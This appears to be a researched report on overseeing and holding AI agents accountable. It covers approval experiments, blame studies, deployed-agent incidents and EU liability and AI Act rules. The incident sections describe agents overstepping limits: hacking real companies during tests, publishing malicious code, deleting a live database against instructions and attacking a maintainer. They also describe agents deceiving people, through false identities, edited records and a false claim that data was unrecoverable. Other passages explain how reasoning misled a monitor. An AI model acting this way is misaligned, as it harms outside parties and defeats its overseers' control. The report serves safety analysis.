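People may approve harmful actions because the requests contain too little information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know where the file's contents came from.

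Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Safe requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
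| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

The last display stated what the action would do, given the earlier steps: the file came from raw invoice rows, and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The display was based on a record of past events, although it resembles a forecast. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the consequence display.

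Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. They would probably be less alert at work, where harmful requests are rare. The test also used only correct consequence statements. Hossain and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether people notice wrong or incomplete ones, which is the central question about false comfort. They cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's trace faster but also increased their false confidence.

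In a separate test with two agents, the software that produced the consequence statements acted as a gate without human help. It reduced the attacks that led to an unsafe action from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate decide clear cases and sending people the cases where it lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

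In *Foresee* (2026), a study of generated previews, users understood that a warning showed a possible outcome, but saw little reason to look at it unless it concerned something they could check or change right then. A warning about lost claims would therefore be more useful next to the button that approves the deletion than in a weekly report.

### Fewer requests and the power to refuse

If people approve too much because they receive too many requests, sending them fewer might help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant,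 including the seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | Model refers some | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |

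Getting fewer requests did not make people more likely to refuse them. Those who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Setting the rules also took time, so they saved little time overall. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a company cannot judge whether its approval system works by how in control its users feel.

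Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a traveller may welcome an offer of $12 insurance. Between 35 and 59 per cent of those asked also approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which is harder to defend. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, and no real files or money were at stake.

Asking for approval at better moments can at least save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Weitekamp, MacLellan and their colleagues used a model of how people find and fix errors to decide when an agent should pause for confirmation. Compared with confirming only at the end, this timing cut the time 48 participants needed by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of them preferred it. The results do not show that this timing prevents more harm.

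Participants in the approval experiments could refuse any request they saw without penalty, whereas employees may face deadlines and a manager who wants the job finished. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing one action may not prevent the outcome. None of the approval experiments tested whether people review more carefully when a refusal is final and their employer supports it. The case for giving reviewers real power to refuse therefore rests mainly on common sense and on the fact that reviewers without that power cannot stop the agent.

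### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the reputations of the system and the company behind it. An employee who approves a deletion after reading a forecast that it would do no harm could be in this position, because the log would contain the employee's name and the time of the approval, but perhaps not the manager's decision to leave the claims system disconnected.

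In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about a crash in which both the driver and the automated system failed to act. They mainly blamed the driver, even when they accepted that the driver had become less aware of the situation and less able to intervene. Other studies cited in the paper found that blame shifts towards the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver has no wheel, pedals or switch to take over with. Giving someone an approval button may likewise shift blame to them, even if they had no realistic chance of spotting the problem.

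*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports a study in which 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. But each story in the study had either a human or a machine driving, so it does not show how people divide blame when the two share control.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants read stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, then rate from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI were to blame. The stories varied in how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, the average rating was 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, the ratings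 were almost the same, at 49.4 and 73.2.

People seem to blame the user much less once the AI chooses the method, but giving the AI more autonomy than that seems to make little difference. In another version of the story that included the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they didn't see the AI as less of a cause.

A stored forecast might shift some blame back to the user, who could no longer claim ignorance. Participants rated the user's ability to foresee the harm at 81 when the user ordered the hacking, but only 42.3 when the AI chose the method. Carro and Lagnado did not test whether a forecast changes these judgments. Their participants also read a short story about an obvious crime, and a court with months to examine a disputed mistake may judge differently.

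### Delegating a lie

Some people may prefer not to know what their agent will do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported. They could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave the job to a simple program in one of three ways:

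- When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.
- When they wrote a rule for what the program should report for each number, about 75 per cent were.
- When they chose example data to train the program, about 50 per cent chose honest data.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

The results were almost the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants. In the second, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial made cheating easier because people could get the program to lie without telling it to. Delegation had less effect when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die game they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people.

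However, the language models were more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat fully. Human agents followed about 25 to 40 per cent of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in a game about declaring income for tax. Newer models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message, which works only if somebody has anticipated that kind of cheating.

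Simulation could make it harder to delegate a lie without admitting it. If a participant turned the dial to maximum profit and the program replied that it would report a six for a roll of one, the participant would have to approve the lie or change the setting, much like someone writing a rule. Köbis and colleagues did not test this, but they advise against designs that let people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. A manager could still stay ignorant by not reading the forecast, so the company would have to make the agent wait until the manager had read it and made a decision.

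## Incidents and surveys from deployed agents

People in an experiment know that little is at stake, so real accidents are a useful check on laboratory results. Four questions matter for each accident: whether anyone foresaw the harm, whether the forecast changed what the agent did, whether investigators could reconstruct the episode, and who accepted responsibility. The published accounts of the incidents below describe no separate simulator like SafePred's, and any forecasts were predictions the agents wrote in their own reasoning. Several agents also mistook the real world for a simulation, an error that the experiments on forecasting did not test.

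### Tests that reached real companies

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can break into computers. In a typical exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January.

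| Model | What it did | Did it recognise that the target was real? | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after losing access to its target | It raised the possibility briefly | It tried to abandon the task eight times but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target | Yes, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise | No |
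| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public software repository | Briefly, before deciding that everything was simulated | No |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | Only late in the run | Yes, when it recognised the company |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the code on the real internet would be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and published the code. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the repository removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely examine new software. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.

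The forecast made little difference to what the model did. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, then let the model continue. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from 11 per cent to about 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. An explicit notice that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by the original route, but it still searched for a simulated way to publish the code in 22 per cent of continuations.

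Mythos 5 judged the same evidence far more accurately outside the task than during it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for only 1 per cent. The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88 per cent of answers, but by the time it published the code it almost never did. A company that wants an honest forecast from an agent should therefore ask before the agent settles on a plan, or ask a copy that has not seen the plan.

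The internal research model stopped without prompting once it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When the instructions allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

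### What the transcripts could and could not settle

Anthropic had complete transcripts, so it could establish in detail what the models did, but working out why was harder. In July, it said the models had believed they were in a simulation, so the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it withdrew that diagnosis, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs. After the replays, it attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

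Anthropic also used experimental tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tools found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools' output can include fabricated details. An investigator can therefore be sure that Mythos 5 wrote down a warning and then dismissed it, but can't be sure that it was sincere.

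The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews episodes afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. OpenAI's evaluations found that reasoning usually helps monitors, but here it contained a false claim about the world that the monitor treated as true. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating large differences, would guard against this.

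Checks that run before an action takes effect would have done better, though not in every case. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's automatic mode would have refused 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. The classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's released products would have stopped all three incidents, but Anthropic had left them off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

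Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it also listed precautions that Irregular could have taken. This commits Anthropic to repairing the testing process but does not settle who would pay for any damage. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

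Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training of one included tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish, instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the other, which staff found more usable, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. This decision was one of the most important, but it was not in any transcript from the incidents, so an auditor who had only the agent's log could not have discovered it.

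### The British incident and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

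AISI was not watching the agents as they worked. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, then reconstructed them using automated searches and expert reading. Reconstruction was harder than in the account deletion for two reasons. When somebody challenged the malicious code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so an investigator relying on the public website would have seen an altered record. Another agent left messages and materials online that agents in later runs found and used, so studying those later runs in isolation could not fully explain them.

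UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had left internet access open, switched off the developers' safeguards and, in some runs, given the agent faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible unless it went outside its limits. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". However, some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five.

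The institute's researchers then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In one set of trials, they let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. In a second set, they asked the agent directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

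With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 facts added. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 trials. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly because it suspected it was being tested.

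The size of this gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The replays were also simulations, so a model was correct if it said that nothing in them was real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence, because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they are not.

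These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an explicit notice made Mythos 5 stop. Where the information appeared may explain much of the difference. Anthropic put its notice in the latest result the model had received, whereas AISI put its facts in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 per cent of the time three turns later.

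If an agent correctly forecasts harm when asked a separate question but doesn't act on that forecast, a safeguard can act on it instead. A company could pause an agent before any irreversible action, ask a separate copy whether outsiders might be harmed, and block the action if the answer is yes. This check would often have stopped the attack in the AISI replays with several added facts. It would have been much less reliable with the original summary, because Mythos 5 then tended to answer that the maintainer was simulated. Showing the copy only the raw evidence, without the agent's own account of it, might help, as it did in Anthropic's test.

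### Keeping rehearsal separate from reality

Simulating before acting depends on a clear distinction between trying an action out and doing it for real. In Anthropic's tests, the only thing keeping the models inside the exercise was a false statement that they had no internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

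The same principle applies if the company with the inactive customer accounts has its agent rehearse the deletion on a copy of the database before running it on the original. If the agent has passwords for both databases and they respond to the same commands, it could run the rehearsal on the original by mistake and delete the real accounts. Telling the agent which database is which may not prevent this, given how quickly Mythos 5 stopped following a reminder. The company could instead run the rehearsal without the live system's password or a network connection to it, and have the gate release the password for one approved action at a time. The log should record which system each command reached, using information from the network rather than from the agent.

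The barrier also needs testing. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the exercises began would have helped reveal the problem. After its own incident, UK AISI began building finer network controls and monitors that can stop an agent from acting outside an exercise while it is running.

Training may also make the agent's judgement less reliable. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this may bias models towards thinking they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive in a computer task and justified it by saying that the website or program was not real. The model was right, but it was learning in an environment where such conduct harmed no one.

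Agents that can tell a rehearsal from reality create a different problem, because they may behave differently in each. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they said that the environment was simulated, so they might be safer in real use than in these tests. By contrast, Opus 5.5 may have behaved well in AISI's replay because it thought it was being tested. A sandbox can still show accurately what a given command would do to a database, but it is less reliable for predicting which command the agent will choose when the database is real.

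### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. He described the episode in public posts as it unfolded, but none of the posts that drew attention at the time included a forecast of the deletion's effects.

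Afterwards the agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it using Replit's rollback feature. The agent also gave reasons for its actions, including that it had panicked. Like the PocketOS agent's list of broken rules, these stated reasons are poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised an investigation. The company also began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not damage live data. The supplier was easy to identify and had a paying customer and a reputation to protect. It accepted responsibility within days, even though nobody had predicted the harm.

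### A contribution with no clear author

The next case is well documented publicly, but it was not obvious who was accountable for it. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) describes how an agent using the account name crabby-rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, on 9 February 2026. Two days later it submitted code to SymPy, an algebra program. No person had vouched for either contribution. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the first because the project does not accept work from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of insecurity.

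The code, the rejection and the post were all public, so there was little doubt about the sequence of events. But the account name did not show who had set up the agent or what instructions it had. Shambaugh later reported that the operator had come forward anonymously. Even a correct forecast that the post would hurt Shambaugh would not have given him an identifiable person to ask for an explanation or a correction.

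Open-source projects rely on people who can explain their work and confirm that they have the right to submit it. Manita and Amari compared the rules of six organisations and found that only two deal explicitly with a contributor that is not a person:

| Organisation | Who answers for a contribution | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | A person, who counts as the author and must be able to answer reviewers' questions | Prohibited |
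| matplotlib | A person, who must understand the change and explain why it is right | Prohibited, with bans and reports to the hosting site |
| OpenInfra | The contributor, who must label AI-generated work and understand it | No explicit rule |
| SymPy | The contributor, who must understand the code | No explicit rule |
| Apache Software Foundation | The contributor, under a licence agreement | No explicit rule |
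| Linux Foundation | The contributor, with guidance mainly about licensing | No explicit rule |

The same agent therefore broke matplotlib's rules, but SymPy's rules didn't cover it. Someone pointed out on SymPy's mailing list that the project's policy assumed a human operator, and that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". Manita, one of the paper's two authors, proposed an amendment on 13 February. SymPy closed the proposal without adopting it, and the issue was still open in May.

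A prohibition gives maintainers a reason to reject an agent's work, but it does not help them find the person behind the agent. OpenInfra requires contributors to label work that AI generated or assisted with. The label shows reviewers that AI was used, but not whether anyone has agreed to answer for the result. A project that wanted to admit agents could require a named person to sponsor each account before it submits anything. Manita and Amari examined the wording of the rules, not how well they work, so it is unknown how often the two prohibitions keep agents out.

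Reviewers also have limited time. The software project curl stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws in February 2026 because it could not keep up with low-quality AI-generated reports. Manita and Amari observe that AI has made contributions less work to produce without reducing the work of trustworthy review.

### Harm that nobody notices and harm that never happens

These incidents are not a representative sample of what agents do, because an incident can be reported only if someone notices it. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the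 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious, but few victims of an agent could carry out such a search.

The published rates are hard to compare. In July, Anthropic reported six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122, or about one in 12. AISI gave its agents internet access and a very hard task, whereas Anthropic's total included every run in which a model could have got online. Neither figure measures how often agents cause harm in ordinary office work, where users do not usually ask them to carry out attacks.

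Selection bias also hides evidence in favor of simulation. If a simulator had warned that customers would lose their claims and a gate had stopped the deletion, there would have been no angry customers and no news story. The company might not have known it had avoided harm, since a correctly blocked action looks much like a false alarm until somebody investigates. A collection of incidents can therefore show how safeguards fail but not how often they succeed. To estimate that, companies would have to publish how many actions their gates blocked and investigate a random sample to see how many would have done harm. They would also have to sample the actions the gates allowed.

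Few companies publish anything close to this. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Among the 13 agents with the most autonomy, they found safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four. For many business products, they could not tell whether customers could monitor the individual steps of an agent's work.

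The index measures what companies disclose, so some may run careful tests and keep the results private. A customer choosing an agent cannot tell which ones do. Disclosure also makes a company look worse than a competitor that says nothing. Anthropic and AISI feature heavily in this account partly because they investigated themselves and published the results.

### Whether accountability needs new management

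Companies that deploy agents also have to decide whether their existing chains of responsibility are good enough. *Agentic AI at Scale* (2025), an article by Renieris, Kiron and colleagues for MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, reports a survey of a panel of AI experts. Of those who responded, 69 per cent agreed that holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches, and 25 per cent disagreed.

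BCG has since attributed the 69 per cent to a survey of executives. Such a survey might show what companies intend to do, but the original article reports the views of a panel of experts whom the editors chose for their knowledge of the subject, so it supports only the claim that most of these experts agreed.

The statement's wording also makes the disagreement hard to interpret. It refers to holding the AI accountable, so an expert could reject it because existing management is adequate or because only people and organisations can be accountable. Experts who agreed may have had very different changes in mind, from faster monitoring to a named owner for every agent. The incidents give some support to both sides. Replit's chief executive could answer for a deleted database, as heads of companies have long answered for faulty products. But AISI needed new monitoring because its agents could,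 within three days, do things its staff had not thought to watch for, and SymPy had no rule for a contributor without a person behind it.

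## What laws and regulators require

Courts and legislatures can decide who pays for a harm even when nobody can explain why a machine acted as it did. Most of their rules for AI agents are new, and some of the most important have not yet taken effect. Much older rules for automated trading give a better idea of what works.

### Blaming the machine

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but Air Canada did not accept claims after travel and refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal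 called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt won without showing why the chatbot had made the mistake. He had kept a screenshot of its answer, which another page of the same website contradicted. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. A claimant may find it harder to prove who caused the harm when an agent acts and several companies supplied parts of it.

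A California law, AB 316, rules out one version of the airline's argument. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was partly at fault. An agent's stored forecast could therefore be important evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable.

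### Liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* set this date, which is one day earlier than the original. An agent already in use by then will normally stay under the older rules, unless an update or the agent's own learning changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

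Under the recitals, or explanatory notes, to the European Union's directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm the product causes. Matthias, by contrast, worried that nobody could fairly answer for a machine that learns. To escape liability on grounds of ignorance, the manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. A stored forecast of no harm would not prove this.

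If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court deciding whether it is defective must consider its failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A company that sells a simulator or gate as protection against harmful deletions could therefore have to defend the product whenever it fails to prevent one. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation if an employee of the deployer ignored the warning. If both the agent and a simulator built into it are defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from either manufacturer.

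If a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, the directive also lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, require the defendant to compile new documents from its data, and ask for those documents in an understandable form. A company using a gate like DreamGuard, whose predictions are numbers with no readable meaning, might have to do more than hand over the numbers.

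Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The court presumes a defect, however, if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence as required;
- the product did not comply with mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, including any rule that it must keep logs; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

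The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Claimants can rely on this rule without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps best with a good record of what the agent predicted and did.

### The deleted accounts in court

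The customers who lost their claims would probably get nothing under the new directive. It entitles individuals to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, such as the company's customer records. A lost claim for money is also a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover by itself. A customer whose private photographs disappeared with the account would have a better case, unless there was a backup. National law would determine whether the customer could recover anything for the photographs' sentimental value.

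Other laws, which the directive leaves in place, fit the case better. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. If the company broke its duty to protect the data, it must compensate customers for the resulting damage unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The customers could also sue for breach of contract, or for negligence. In a negligence case, they would typically have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care to avoid a foreseeable loss. The effect of the forecast would then depend on its content and on what the company knew about the simulator:

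| Stored record | Likely effect for the company | Likely effect for the simulator's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of no harm from a well-tested simulator with access to the claims system | Helps, because it suggests that the company took care | Hurts, because the simulator missed a harm it had the data to predict |
| Forecast of no harm, and an email telling the company that the simulator could not read the claims system | Hurts, because the company relied on a check it knew to be incomplete | Helps, because the supplier disclosed the limitation |
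| Forecast that lists open claims as unknown | Hurts, because the company went ahead without finding out | Helps |
| Forecast that customers will lose their claims | Hurts badly | Helps |
| No forecast, although the company paid for a simulator | Uncertain, because the company has to explain why it did not use the simulator or keep the result | Uncertain |

The agent's provider could be in either position. If it built the simulator into the agent and told the company no further checks were needed, the second forecast in the table would hurt the provider too.

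A forecast can be good evidence even if it was wrong. To use one to show that the company had a warning, the customers need to prove that the record is genuine and that somebody at the company saw it or should have seen it. The forecast's accuracy matters more if the company uses it to show that the deletion looked safe, because the court would want to know how often the simulator had missed harm in the past. In 2025 a committee of the US federal judiciary proposed holding machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony when no expert presents it.

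### Logging under the EU AI Act

Liability law mostly applies after a harm. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies beforehand, but most of the relevant ones cover only high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

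The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that the existing definitions cover them, but calls its views on agents preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that an agent's field of use, not its design, determines whether it is high-risk. The high-risk rules would probably cover an agent that decides who keeps a welfare benefit, but probably not one that deletes inactive shop accounts, however freely it acted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that even in fields the Act lists as high-risk, it exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people.

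High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying certain risks, to monitoring the system after its sale and to monitoring its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a specific list of items to record. The text does not mention forecasts or rejected options, so whether a company must log them is a matter of interpretation:

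- A forecast of harm to someone's health, safety or rights has the best claim to be a relevant event, especially if a gate blocked the action because of it.
- A forecast of no harm is a less obvious case. But a provider cannot find out how often its simulator misses harm unless it can compare forecasts with outcomes, which is part of monitoring the system after its sale.
- A rejected option that looked harmless, such as archiving the accounts, has the weakest claim. An investigator would find it useful, but nothing in the article clearly requires it.

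The Commission must issue guidelines on these duties, and these could settle the matter. The Act requires outcomes such as traceability but lets companies choose the architecture, so they do not have to simulate actions.

If a high-risk system automatically logs its forecasts, *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short, because the EU product liability directive usually gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months could destroy the relevant forecast well before a claim arrives.

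### Oversight under the EU AI Act

As well as logging, the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely, and must remain aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A stop button would have been little use against an agent that deleted a database in nine seconds, so a provider might need to build in a pause before irreversible actions to meet this duty.

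*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically meet the recording duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. For example, a log of every deletion would not show whether a supervisor could have known about the open claims. The format for signed records of an agent's work proposed in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) illustrates the same problem. It requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the names of human reviewers optional, so a company could fill in every required field without showing that anyone had checked the work. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, have not reported results from using the format.

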